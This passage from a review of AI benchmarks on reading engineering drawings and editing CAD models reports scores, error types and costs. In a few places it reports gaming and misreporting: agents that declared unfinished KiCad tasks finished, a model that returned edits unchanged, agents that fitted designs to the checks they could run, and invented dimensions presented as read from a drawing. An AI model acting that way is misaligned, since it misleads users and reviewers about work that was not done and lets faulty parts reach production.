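Scores fall steadily as the tasks move from reading words to relating one view to another. The bottom row probably covers only about 50 questions, since its scores move in steps of two points. The scores may also be somewhat inflated. For many questions, the answer key is the majority answer from several strong models, and Kou and colleagues dropped questions without a clear majority, which removed some of the questions that models find hardest.

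Reading notes is less reliable than the top row suggests. While building the collection, the researchers had AI models extract information from each drawing and people with mechanical training correct it. The checkers changed the technical requirements, such as heat treatment and chamfer notation, in 43.7 per cent of audited cases, and the number of views in 41.6 per cent. A model has more to get right in a block of notes than in a question about one title block entry.

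A more recent test gives much the same picture for newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LED-BENCH*, asked 174 questions about 45 complete mechanical sheets and gave credit only when every required part of the answer was correct. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 58.8 per cent. The researchers also sorted a sample of errors, which included building and transport drawings, by the stage at which the reading went wrong:

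- In 12 per cent, the model misread text, a symbol or a shape.
- In 17 per cent, it read the information correctly but attached it to the wrong object.
- In 47 per cent, it had the right objects but got the relation between them wrong, such as which view corresponds to which or which datum applies.
- In 23 per cent, it had the information it needed and failed in the final reasoning or arithmetic.

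Giving the models four enlarged, overlapping pieces of the sheet along with the whole sheet raised average accuracy across the three fields from 36 to 49 per cent, so some errors do come from detail that is hard to see. Having the model first choose at most two regions to reread lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44 to 36 per cent, perhaps because the answer often depends on a view the model left out. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 points higher across all of Parametric CAD Bench, so it would probably read these sheets better too.

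Linking a number on a drawing to the feature it describes remains hard even with a finished 3D solid to compare against. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features*, note that a "10" may be a diameter, a slot width, a fillet radius or a depth. Their system starts with lists of the drawing's labels and the solid's features. Fixed rules first reject impossible pairs, such as a radius label and a slot, and compare the sizes. GPT-4o then looks at the drawing around any label that still has several candidate features.

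On 20 real parts, 84 per cent of the links the system proposed were correct, and it found 90 per cent of the true ones. The rules alone got only about half of their links right, because several features often have the same size. Repeated holes caused much of the remaining error. Only one of the 101 links in the study involved a geometric tolerance, so the study provides almost no evidence about frames like the one on the bolt plate. MechVQA includes geometric tolerances but scores them together with ordinary dimensions.

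### A gap and a wrong number

All these results concern drawings that the model misread although the information was on the sheet. Unreadable drawings are a different problem. If a stain covers the plate's hole diameter, nobody can tell whether it was 8 or 9, and the correct response is to ask the designer. The question-answering tests include almost no such cases. MechVQA and LED-BENCH both discarded illegible sheets and questions without a definite answer.

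A missing dimension usually costs little, because a machinist who sees no diameter stops and calls. If the diameter is wrongly given as 8, the machinist drills it and produces a batch of plates whose holes are too tight for their bolts. Suppose a call costs £40 in lost time and a spoiled batch costs £2,000. Guessing is then worthwhile only if the guess is right more than 98 per cent of the time, and a sheet may have dozens of numbers to guess. A wrong number is also harder to catch later, because it looks like any other dimension to a reviewer.

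Generating code that builds a part makes this worse, because the program needs a value for every size. A model that cannot read a hole's diameter has to invent one for the script to run, and unless it adds a comment, the invented value looks the same as one copied from the drawing. Current benchmarks do little to discourage such guesses. Parametric CAD Bench penalizes a missing dimension as much as a wrong one. LED-BENCH let models mark a question as unanswerable and state their confidence, but neither affected the score.

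Models can find some missing or wrong dimensions when asked to look for them. For MechVQA, experts deleted necessary dimensions from some drawings and put wrong sizes on others. On questions about faults of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 per cent. *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes manual checking as laborious and error-prone too. Kou and colleagues did not measure how well engineers would do on the MechVQA questions.

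Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o reject every candidate for a label, and a person reviewed whatever remained unresolved. The model rejected all the candidates in only one of 101 cases, although about one in six of the links the system proposed was wrong.

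## Autodesk's test of edits requested by professional designers

Engineers spend far more time changing existing designs than making new ones, according to a 2026 hackathon brief from Autodesk, which sells the CAD program Fusion. Autodesk's researchers have tested how well AI models make changes that a professional designer requests in the ordinary way, by talking and pointing at the part. Experts accepted 25 per cent of the edits made by the best AI model, compared with 78 per cent of those made by another human designer. AI models did much better on BenchCAD's editing task, which supplies the part's program and a written instruction.

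### What a small edit requires

Suppose a designer points at the front left hole of the bolt plate and says, "Make this one fit a 10 mm bolt." The editor, human or AI, has to work out which of the four identical holes "this one" means from where the mouse was as the designer spoke. The plate's program drills all four holes with a single command, so changing the diameter in that command would widen the other three. The editor has to separate the chosen hole from the group and leave the rest of the plate unchanged.

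The new hole should be about 11 mm wide, to keep the same 1 mm clearance around the bolt. Its centre should stay 10 mm from both edges even if somebody widens the plate later, so the new command has to use the same guide rectangle as the old one. The editor then looks at the result to check that the larger hole is in the front left corner.

### How the designers made their requests

For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) recruited ten designers with 8 to 13 years of experience in mechanical engineering. The designers opened existing models in Fusion and recorded requests to edit them, as if asking a colleague. They made three requests per model, for edits they expected to take two, five and ten minutes. Half of the models were single parts and half were assemblies of up to 30 components.

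The designers typed a quarter of the 192 requests. For the rest, they recorded the screen while they talked and moved the mouse over the model, and in two thirds of these videos they also drew on the screen. Typing took longer than talking, although the typed requests contained fewer words.

The designer who made each request also carried it out. A second designer then carried it out after seeing only the request and the original model. This second edit is the human baseline because it shows how well a professional can follow someone else's request.

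GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same requests, with a transcript that timestamped each word. Gemini could take the video directly, while the other two received one frame per second. The harness let each model import the part, write and run a CadQuery script to change it, and view images of the result. The models could inspect and refine their work up to ten times, according to McCarthy and Perrett's July 2026 account for Autodesk Research.

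One disadvantage for the AI models was that they received each part as a STEP file, without the history of operations that made it. Half of the original CAD models had such a history, which the designers working in Fusion could presumably use.

Five experts rated each edit using pictures taken from seven directions. They gave one score from 1 to 7 for following the instruction and another for quality, and an edit was acceptable if its median score was at least 5 on both. An acceptable edit may not be ready to manufacture, because a 5 for following the instruction still allows small errors or omissions, and experts can't see from a picture that a hole is half a millimetre too narrow.

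### What the experts accepted

| Who made the edit | Edits that produced a valid solid | Volume overlap with the requester's own edit | Edits the experts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who made the request | – | – | 82% |
| Second designer | 100% | 0.76 | 78% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 0.57 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 0.30 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 0.18 | 5% |

The second designer did almost as well as the requester, so the requests were clear enough for a professional to follow. Failed scripts explain only part of the models' low scores. Even among edits that produced a valid solid, the experts accepted only about 17 per cent of Gemini's and 12 per cent of Claude's.

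The second designers did about equally well on easy and hard requests but spent longer on the hard ones. GPT and Claude did better on the easy requests, while Claude and Gemini spent no more time on hard requests than on easy ones. The experts rated human edits highest when the request included a drawing, but the models' ratings showed no such gain.

When asked to edit a drone, GPT and Gemini both identified the rotors and arms and made the right number of copies, but put them in the wrong places. Both models could view images of the result, yet they ended the task without detecting the mistake. When asked to edit a gear, Claude abandoned the original part and wrote a script for a new one. That is a poor way to make a small change because it could alter any of the original dimensions. In another request, the designer drew several arrows while talking, and GPT matched the words to the right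 arrows and made the edit correctly.

The models were slower than the designers but cheaper. Running a model on all 192 requests cost about $200, or roughly $1 per edit. The designers took 4.4 minutes per edit on average, which costs about $4.40 at the $60 an hour that Perrett and colleagues assumed. Allowing for rejected edits, an acceptable edit costs about $4 from GPT 5.2 and between $5 and $6 from a designer. This comparison leaves out the time someone would need to check GPT 5.2's edits, about three-quarters of which were unacceptable.

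### Why AI judges and geometric scores are a poor substitute for experts

An automatic check would solve that problem, but Perrett and colleagues found that neither geometric scores nor AI judges agreed well with the experts. Volume overlap is unreliable partly because most requests allow more than one good answer. The second designers' edits had an average overlap of only 0.76 with the requesters' edits, although the experts accepted most of them. The method that agreed best with the experts' ratings used an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the two results, but it missed some bad edits that looked similar to the right one.

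The researchers also had each of the three models judge the edits, using the same two scales as the experts. The table shows the percentage of edits that each judge accepted.

| Who made the edit | Human experts | GPT 5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second designer | 78 | 45 | 99 | 61 |
| GPT 5.2 | 25 | 30 | 93 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 73 | 54 |
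| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 15 | 64 | 53 |

All three AI judges ranked the human designers first, and GPT and Gemini ranked all four editors in the same order as the experts. So an AI judge can give a rough idea of which system is better, but it is much worse at deciding whether to accept a particular edit. Gemini rejected only 7 in 100 of GPT's edits, while the experts rejected 75. GPT was the best of the three judges, but it rejected more than half of the human designers' edits. The experts' combined ratings had a reliability of 0.88 out of 1, so disagreement among the experts can't explain the gap between them and the AI judges.

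The figures for Claude's edits are also odd. Only 42 per cent produced a valid solid, but as judges Gemini accepted 64 per cent and Claude accepted 53 per cent. Either the judges accepted edits that had no valid solid, or the percentages leave out some failures.

A model needs the same skill to judge an edit as to check its own work, which may be why extra rounds of refinement didn't fix the drone. An AI judge also produced the likeness scores in RealCADBench, so they deserve similar caution.

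### BenchCAD's 748 written edits

In BenchCAD's editing task, a model receives a part's CadQuery program and a written instruction, and must return the program with the smallest change that does the job. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 748 edits into five types, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

- 180 replace one number with another, such as changing a radius from 4.5 to 5.85.
- 104 transform the whole part, for example by rotating it 90 degrees.
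- 111 work out a new value from an existing one, such as making a bore twice as wide as the hub is tall.
- 199 add or remove a feature, such as a 6 mm hole.
- 154 rebuild part of the shape, for example by replacing sloping arms and a raised centre with a flat cross.

Ordinary IoU would be misleading here, because the original part already resembles the target. The researchers instead measure how much of the gap between the two the model closed:

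score = (IoU of edited part with target − IoU of original with target) ÷ (1 − IoU of original with target)

A part that ends up further from the target than the original scores 0. Three models left the raised centre of the motor end cap solid. Their edits raised the part's IoU with the target from 0.941 to 0.961, which closed 0.020 of the 0.059 gap to a perfect match and scored 0.34. The models had cut the wider hole before adding the raised centre, so the raised centre covered the hole. The correct program cuts the hole last.

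The bolt plate shows how the score treats other mistakes. Suppose the instruction is to widen all four holes from 9 to 10 mm. By exact volumes, the results would be:

| Plate that the model returns | IoU with the target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.987 | 0 |
| All four holes 9.5 mm wide | 0.994 | 0.48 |
| Two holes 10 mm wide, two still 9 mm | 0.994 | 0.50 |
| All four holes correct, but the plate 1 mm thinner | 0.90 | 0 |
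| All four holes correct, nothing else changed | 1.00 | 1 |

The score falls sharply when an edit makes unwanted changes to the rest of the part, which suits an editing test. But a plate with two holes too narrow for the new bolts still gets half marks.

GPT-5.3 with thinking had the highest average score, 0.865, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.853 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.837. Without thinking, GPT-5.3 scored 0.740. The strongest models made nearly all the simple changes correctly and lost most of their points on the rebuilds.

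The researchers also sorted the failed edits by cause, and several causes involve skills that the bolt plate edit requires. Some models changed the wrong feature, such as the front bore rather than the rear one, or bevelled every top edge instead of only the outer rim. Others made only part of the change, such as scaling two of four legs. In about half of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking returned the original program unchanged. Users can easily catch this by comparing the files, but those who don't may assume the edit was made.

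Zhang and colleagues check for unwanted changes by comparing the edited part with the target everywhere outside a box around the feature that should change. They warn that this check can miss small shifts in dimensions.

### Replacing the words with a picture

For 100 of the edits, the researchers replaced the written instruction with a picture of the finished part. In this test, the models could not recover exact dimensions. The four OpenAI models had average scores between 0.04 and 0.34, and they scored close to zero on changes to a number and zero on rebuilds.

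Adding a picture of the original part to the instruction made little difference overall. OpenAI's o3 gained about 7 points, perhaps because the picture clarified phrases such as "the longer end", but GPT-5.3 in thinking mode lost 20 points on the rebuilds. Autodesk's models didn't benefit from the designers' drawings either, and in both tests the models relied mostly on the words.

### Newer models and bare solids

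Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on Autodesk's requests. The leaderboard on Autodesk's *neuralCAD Edit* page is open to submissions but listed only the original three models, all released in 2025. McCarthy and Perrett's July account covers the same three.

The closest substitute is CADGenBench, which includes 32 edits to parts supplied as STEP files, according to HuggingAI4Engineering's *CADGenBench (Inputs)*. The instructions describe the change and include no video. Agent Research Primer's *CAD Generation* gives scores of 0.635 for Claude Opus 5, 0.629 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.578 for Qwen3.8-Max. The share of the gap closed, calculated much as in BenchCAD, makes up 60 per cent of the score. Another 30 per cent depends on whether the part still fits the same fixture, and 10 per cent on whether it has the right number of separate pieces, through holes and internal cavities.

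An unchanged part can still score points on the last two measures, so the first is a better measure of the edit itself. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the first, at 0.497, so it closed about half the gap. An older model scored 0.865 on BenchCAD, where it could read and change the part's program. The two tests also use different parts and instructions, so not having the program in Autodesk's test probably accounts for only some of the difference.

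Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than the older Opus 5 on the drawings in Parametric CAD Bench, so it may also be better at editing. It did less well on the benchmark's 60 text tasks, half of which ask for a new part and half for a part and then a change to it. Chen and colleagues report an average of 61.03 per cent over the whole benchmark. Given the model's much higher score on the drawings, that implies an average of between 45 and 50 per cent on the text tasks, depending on how they weight the three groups. It doesn't show how many marks the model lost on the changes.

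### Whether editing is easier than making a new part

The tables in the BenchCAD paper suggest that editing is easier for models than generating a part. The caption of one chart describes editing as harder for every model, but this is probably a mistake. GPT-5.3 closed 0.865 of the gap on the edits, while the parts it generated from pictures had an average IoU of only 0.21. The two measures are different, but the editing score is stricter, since an end cap left unedited scores 0 on it and 0.941 on ordinary IoU.

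*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) also found editing much easier than generation. In 1,071 cases a model passed only the editing task, and in 231 it passed only the generation task. In both benchmarks, the model starts an edit with a working part whose dimensions are nearly all correct, and the instruction states the change in words. To generate a part, the model has to get all the dimensions right itself.

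*mrCAD* (2025) reports the opposite result. It collected 6,082 games in which one player described a design and another tried to draw it, then refined it over further rounds. Vision-language models followed the instructions for the first version better than the instructions for refining it. The players gave these instructions in text and drawings, and a refinement makes sense only in relation to what is already on the screen. A model that misjudges which line the other player means will change the wrong one.

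Autodesk's requests are closer to the *mrCAD* games than to BenchCAD. "Change the hole diameter from 9 to 10" matches a named value in the plate's program, so the model can find that value by reading the program. With "make this one fit a 10 mm bolt", the model has to identify the hole from speech, the mouse position and a solid whose holes have no names. Autodesk did not test the same models on making new parts, so its results don't show whether they find editing harder.

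### Image generators redraw everything

All the edits described so far change a program or a solid. An engineer who has only a scan of the bolt plate's drawing could instead ask an image generator to change "80" to "85". The generator would produce a new picture, and any line or number in it could differ from the original.

*SAGE* (2026) compares the two approaches on a diagram of the parts of a Kubernetes system, which runs programs across many computers. The image model made the requested changes and the diagram remained understandable, but after repeated edits the layout had drifted slightly, the lettering had changed and parts of the picture no longer matched in style. The other approach stored the diagram as structured data and ran fixed checks on it, while the image model had no such checks to ensure that the connecting lines still joined the right boxes. This is only one diagram, but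 it shows that side effects can accumulate even when each edit appears to succeed.

Image generators may also fail to make the requested change. In *Charts Are Not Images* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-Image and three other image editors often changed scientific charts incorrectly, although some of the results looked consistent. Models did much better when they edited the text file behind a diagram. In *VCG-Bench* (2026), which tested small changes to such files, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest for following the instructions, with 0.94 out of 1. The edited diagrams kept their layout and style.

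None of these three tests used dimensioned engineering drawings, where small unintended changes would do more harm. A reader can still follow a software diagram if its lettering changes a little, but if the generator turns "4× ⌀9" into "4× ⌀8" while changing the hole spacing, the shop will drill holes too small for the bolts.

Edits made by an image generator are also harder to check. When someone changes a CAD file, a program can compare the old and new versions and list every dimension that differs, so the reviewer can concentrate on those. But an image generator redraws the whole sheet, so the reviewer has to check every line and number.

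## Operating CAD programs: AutoCAD-Bench and its alternatives

An AI agent can edit a CAD file by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, by writing a script for the design software to run, or by calling functions that the software offers through a connector. Researchers have tested the first two methods most, and agents are not yet reliable at either. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 46 per cent of a set of AutoCAD drawings by screen control. In September, the best system averaged 61 per cent on Parametric CAD Bench, where agents write scripts for FreeCAD.

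### Adding one hole in three ways

Suppose the bolt plate needs a fifth 9 mm hole in its exact centre.

An agent working through the screen receives a screenshot, finds the hole tool and clicks on the plate. If the plate is 100 mm wide and spans 1,000 pixels on the screen, a click five pixels off puts the hole 0.5 mm out of place. The agent can avoid this error by typing the coordinates on AutoCAD's command line, but it still has to judge from the picture whether the command worked. Two identical circles drawn on top of each other look like one, and a view from above doesn't show whether a hole goes all the way through.

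A script sets the position exactly and returns text to the agent, including error messages and any measurements it requests. The plate with four holes has a volume of 47,455 mm³, and the fifth hole should reduce that to 46,819 mm³. If the volume hasn't changed, the hole is missing. A misplaced hole also gives 46,819 mm³, so the agent has to request the hole's position too. A script can only do what its programming interface allows, and a stand-alone script builds its own copy of the part, separate from the design a colleague has open. Some programs remove the second limit. SolidWorks, for instance, lets scripts act on an open design through Windows' Component Object Model.

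A connector gives the agent a list of ready-made functions, such as one that adds a hole given a face, a position and a diameter. The agent does not have to find buttons or write geometry code, but it sees only what the functions return. If the hole function drills 5 mm deep by default, a hole in a 10 mm plate stops halfway through, and the agent still receives a message that the command succeeded. If the list has no function for recessing a bolt head, the agent has to improvise or give up.

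### AutoCAD-Bench: drawing with the mouse and keyboard

AutoCAD-Bench tests AI agents that operate AutoCAD, Autodesk's general drafting program. Its data page, *AutoCAD-Bench Tasks*, lists 21 flat drawings with dimensions and 29 models in 3D. For each task, the agent gets a written prompt and a picture of the finished sheet, and has to reproduce the drawing on a desktop computer. The scorer also has a correct AutoCAD file, which the agent must not see.

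AutoCAD keeps the object in an area called model space and the sheet for printing in a separate layout. The 3D tasks require real solids in model space and the complete sheet on the layout, so an agent that drew flat lines resembling a solid would fail even if its sheet matched the picture.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 46 per cent is 23 of the 50 tasks. Long drawings are hard to do this way because small slips add up. If a drawing takes 100 actions and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of drawings will contain no slips. The agent can undo a slip, but only if it detects it. Later scores on this test will need the same caution as BenchCAD's, because the correct files are public.

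Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* gave an agent 25 tasks in KiCad, a free program for circuit design, and the agent completed four. Those four each involved changing a single component in an existing schematic. The agent failed all 16 tasks that required a schematic from scratch. In 16 runs, it reached the limit on steps without declaring that it had finished. It declared the other nine finished, but five of those were wrong. These five would be worse for a user than the 16 unfinished runs, which are visibly incomplete. About 80 per cent of the errors that Snorkel AI noted involved planning, perceiving the screen or navigating the program inefficiently.

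Screen control lets a person follow the agent's work in a familiar program. *New AI agent learns to use CAD to create 3D objects* (Chu, 2025) describes VideoCAD, an MIT tool that turns a 2D sketch into a 3D model by choosing menu options and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. Chu suggests that it could help train engineers and save designers time.

### Parametric CAD Bench: scripts that must leave an editable model

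The first version of Parametric CAD Bench, which appeared in May 2026, asked agents to build 100 parts in FreeCAD from written descriptions. *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*, by hodgesj, quotes the makers' summary, in which GPT-5.5 came first with a score of 0.832 out of 1, working in OpenAI's Codex harness. The makers chose FreeCAD because it is free, runs offline, takes Python scripts and saves the full history of operations. They also required agents to use its sketch-and-feature style of modelling, as in professional programs such as SolidWorks.

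A correct shape alone earns nothing in this test. Chen and colleagues give each model in version 3 one score for shape and another for how many of the requested dimensions their program can find in the model with the right values. They combine the two as a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × shape × dimensions ÷ (shape + dimensions)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose the request for the bolt plate names ten dimensions and the agent builds exactly the right solid, but in a way that keeps the program from finding some of those dimensions in the sketches and operations.

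| Plate that the agent saves | Shape | Dimensions | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten dimensions found | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three not found | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Eight not found | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| None found | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent can't get around this by importing a finished solid as one fixed block. The program rejects a model with no editable operations and sets its shape score to zero, which makes the total score zero too.

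Two parts from version 3 illustrate how the scoring works. One is a flat trussed plate with 18 openings and 86 named dimensions. The scoring program can measure only eight of these on the finished solid, so it looks for the other 78 in the sketches and operations. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code got 74 of the 86 right, but each error deducts a tenth of the dimension score, so its 12 errors reduced that score to zero. Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right and scored 0.999.

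The other part is a connector with a fork at one end and a split ring at the other. Fable 5.1 again got every dimension right, but it scored only 0.265 for shape and 0.419 in total. Some of the marks lost on shape may be unfair, because half of the shape score depends on whether the centres of the part's faces line up with those of the reference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an identical solid built in different steps can lose marks for this. Opus 5.5's connector scored exactly 0.500 for shape, which is what the formula gives a part whose volume, areas and proportions all match but whose face centres don't line up at all, so it may have been nearer to correct than its total of 0.615 suggests.

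Version 2 tightened the checks and version 3 added drawings and edits, so the later scores are not comparable with 0.832. On the 30 tasks in version 3 that ask only for a new part from text, Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 55 per cent. On the 30 that ask for a part and then a changed version of it, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 44 per cent, and all 13 systems scored zero on five of these tasks. A good score on them doesn't prove that the part will survive other changes, because the grading program inspects the two saved models, and the agent may have built the second from scratch instead of editing the first.

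GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 per cent on version 3, lower than its 46 per cent in AutoCAD. The difference isn't evidence that using the mouse works better than writing code, because AutoCAD-Bench gives the agent a picture of the finished sheet to copy, while most of the FreeCAD tasks give it only text, and the two tests count success differently.

### Connectors and vendors' assistants

Most connectors for CAD programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI models access to a program's functions and data. The newsletter CAD+AI (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was connecting Claude to CAD and creative software. It argued that the tools around a model, such as viewers and validation programs, were becoming the important part.

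Autodesk's *AutoCAD Product details* states that with MCP, Autodesk Assistant can interpret a drawing's context and the user's intent, and can check the drawing against a company's CAD standards. Checking standards is a sensible use for a connector, because the agent can get properties such as layer names and text heights from the file instead of reading them from pixels. Interpreting the user's intent is a much larger claim. In Autodesk's own test of designers' requests, experts accepted only a quarter of the best model's edits.

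PTC's connector for Onshape combines two of the approaches, because the model uses it to write FeatureScript code and isn't limited to a fixed list of modelling commands. The model can build shapes that the connector's designers didn't anticipate, but it can also make any mistake that occurs in scripts.

There are fewer independent reports on everyday use than announcements. In August, the journalist Ralph Grabowski tried out some of the new assistants to find out which were worth using (*AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, 2026). By November, he was describing AI as something that could both revive the engineering software industry and undermine it (*CAD Heading into Stormy Waters*, 2026). The CAD+AI newsletter describes a similar threat to start-ups, many of which had bet that AI models would become good at CAD. According to the newsletter, they were proved right when training on mathematics problems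 carried over to CAD, but Anthropic's connectors now compete with them directly.

### How much the harness matters

In the first version of Parametric CAD Bench, changing the harness while keeping the same model moved scores by roughly 10 per cent in either direction. According to handcrafted in *Parametric CAD Bench*, a Hacker News discussion where one of the benchmark's makers answered questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 performed about equally in the simple mini-swe-agent harness. GPT-5.5 pulled ahead only in Codex, while Opus 4.7 did worse in the more complex Claude Code. The makers guessed that the simple harness suits CAD because the model edits, runs and checks its script in a tight loop.

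That pattern did not last in version 3, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent in Claude Code and 58 per cent in mini-swe-agent, a gap small enough to be chance. Claude Code was 8 points ahead on new parts from text but nearly 2 points behind on parts with a later change.

The choice of harness made a bigger difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 31 per cent on the drawing tasks in mini-swe-agent and 17 per cent in Antigravity. The standard mini-swe-agent returns command-line output as text, so a model using it would have to build the part without seeing the drawing. Chen and colleagues therefore added software that turns image data in that text back into a picture, and told the model to look at the picture before starting.

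Autodesk's hackathon brief suggests that the engineering around a model may matter as much as the model, partly because models that persisted longer and reasoned more did better at editing. The version 3 results suggest that the model matters more. Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code added 10 points, and replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in Codex added 27. Both gains are larger than most of the differences between harnesses, including the 8-point gap that Stevenson reports for BenchCAD. However, Autodesk's models could already run and revise their scripts, and a harness probably matters most when it supplies something the model lacks.

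Running the 100 tasks in the first version cost between $3 and $170, depending on the model and harness. In version 3, GPT-6 Astra in Codex cost about $3.20 per task and took 14 minutes on average. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 4 points higher, cost about $5.75 and took 33 minutes.

### What repeated checking catches

Agents that run their own code can correct it, but how much this helps depends on what they check. ModelRift, which sells an editor for AI-written OpenSCAD models, had six agents model the same three printable parts: a bracket, a pair of parts that had to fit together and a screw thread. Three agents wrote CadQuery and three wrote OpenSCAD. In *CadQuery vs OpenSCAD for AI-generated functional parts* (2026), the company reports that looking at rendered pictures caught none of the errors that mattered, and that an agent can query a solid's measurements in CadQuery but not in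 OpenSCAD. The test was very small, but the second finding counts against the language the company's own product uses, so it is probably not advertising.

Chen and colleagues note that CADGenBench accepts finished STEP files made in any way, that its own example system works in repeated rounds, and that entrants can run evaluation tools on their own computers. On its tasks for new parts, the fit with other parts counts for 40 per cent of the score. In a typical check, the part has to fit a fixture with two locating pins and a key that slides into a slot. Even with four holes of the right size, the bolt plate would fail a similar check if one hole were 1 mm out of place.

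Agent Research Primer compares three models in the same coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with 0.405, which combines 0.631 for the right number of pieces, holes and cavities, 0.386 for fit and 0.312 for shape. An agent can easily count the holes in its own model, but to check the fit it has to know what the part fits into.

*CAD-bench*, a 17-task test from a 2026 workshop, goes further by simulating whether mechanisms move. Agents that could run their code did better than models that wrote it in one attempt. The agents produced a right-angle gearbox in 96.9 per cent of attempts, but their average score for whether it worked was only 4.0 per cent. A gearbox can have all its gears and still jam because the teeth don't mesh, and neither a picture nor a successful run of the script will show this.

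Better tools help agents only if the tools test the right thing. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) gave 11 agents tasks based on real industrial parts and published standards, with some dimensions changed so that the agents could not rely on memory. As they worked, the agents could view their parts in 3D and simulate the loads. A separate program then measured each part at its true size and applied loads that the agents had not seen. The best agent scored 75.0 per cent. Agents still struggled with drawings crowded with detail, despite the 3D view. On the design tasks, they fitted their parts too closely to the checks they could run and failed the final ones.

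This could happen with the bolt plate if the available simulation only modeled a downward load on the middle. An agent asked to save weight could thin the corners until the plate just passed, and the plate would then tear in a later test that pulled on one bolt. An engineer who gives an agent a simulation should therefore hold back a few load cases for a final test.

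## CADEngBench: whether a generated part can be changed, loaded and made

A part can closely match its reference shape and still bend under its load, lose a hole when someone changes a dimension, or have walls too thin to machine. Two papers from 2026, both called CADEngBench, test AI-written CadQuery programs for such faults. Both found that the part often fails even when the program runs.

Harmanjot Singh and Abhra Dubey worked on both papers. Singh and colleagues presented the shorter one at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. In August they published the longer one, which doesn't cite the shorter one. The scores are not comparable because the two papers use different parts and models, and give the level names L0 to L3 to partly different checks.

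| | Workshop paper | August paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 parts | 300 parts, each built once and edited once, plus 150 pairs of parts to join |
| Models | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Shape | Closeness to the intended geometry | Stated sizes and holes, and limits on what a shop can make |
| Changed dimensions | Rebuilding the part, plus a logic solver | Rebuilding the part |
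| Physics | Formulas | Simulation, compared with a reference part |

### The workshop paper's four levels

Take an L-shaped steel bracket that supports a shelf. One leg, 100 mm tall, bolts to the wall. The other leg, the arm, sticks out 100 mm and is 40 mm wide and 6 mm thick. A program for this bracket could fail at any of the four levels:

1. **Valid solid.** The program crashes, or it leaves a gap in the surface, so that software cannot tell the inside of the bracket from the outside.
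2. **Right shape.** The program runs, but the arm is 90 mm long.
3. **Changed dimensions.** The program puts a 9 mm bolt hole at a fixed height of 85 mm in the wall leg. At 100 mm the bracket is correct, but if someone shortens the leg to 80 mm, the hole disappears off the end.
4. **Physics.** The bracket has the right outline and rebuilds properly, but the arm is too thin for the shelf.

For the third level, the researchers rebuilt each part with altered dimensions and also used Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Such a solver can check a whole range of values. For example, the hole stays inside the metal when the wall leg is 100, 110 or 120 mm long, but a solver can find that any leg shorter than 89.5 mm cuts into the hole.

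### Calculating the stress in the arm

The fourth level uses formulas like the one for a loaded arm. If the shelf puts 20 kg on the tip, the force is about 200 newtons (N).

- The arm acts as a lever, so the turning effect where it meets the wall leg is 200 N × 100 mm = 20,000 N·mm.
- The arm's resistance to bending depends on its cross-section: width × thickness² ÷ 6 = 40 × 6² ÷ 6 = 240 mm³.
- The stress is 20,000 ÷ 240 = 83 N/mm², or 83 megapascals (MPa).
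- Common structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 MPa, its yield strength. The safety factor is 250 ÷ 83 = 3.

Stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so halving the thickness makes the stress four times as high. The tip's deflection is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, so it becomes eight times as large.

| Arm thickness | Stress | Safety factor | Tip sinks by |
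|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 83 MPa | 3.0 | 0.5 mm |
| 5 mm | 120 MPa | 2.1 | 0.8 mm |
| 4 mm | 188 MPa | 1.3 | 1.6 mm |
| 3 mm | 333 MPa | 0.75 | Bends permanently |

All four arms look like the same rectangle from above. In a side view where the arm is 500 pixels long, halving the thickness moves one edge by 15 pixels, which is easy to miss without the correct bracket alongside. Volume overlap registers the difference, but it doesn't distinguish an arm that is too thin from one that is too thick. Arms of 5 mm and 7 mm score about the same against the 6 mm original, although the thinner one carries twice the stress.

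### One specialised model and some vague requests

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in the workshop paper, passing all four levels on 22 of the 40 tasks. CADCoder, a model specialised in writing CAD code, produced a valid solid on 39 tasks but passed the changed-dimensions level on only two and all four levels on one. It had probably learned to write programs that produce one correct-looking solid, with little in its training to make it link the dimensions together. Allowing several attempts improved the large commercial models' results but not CADCoder's.

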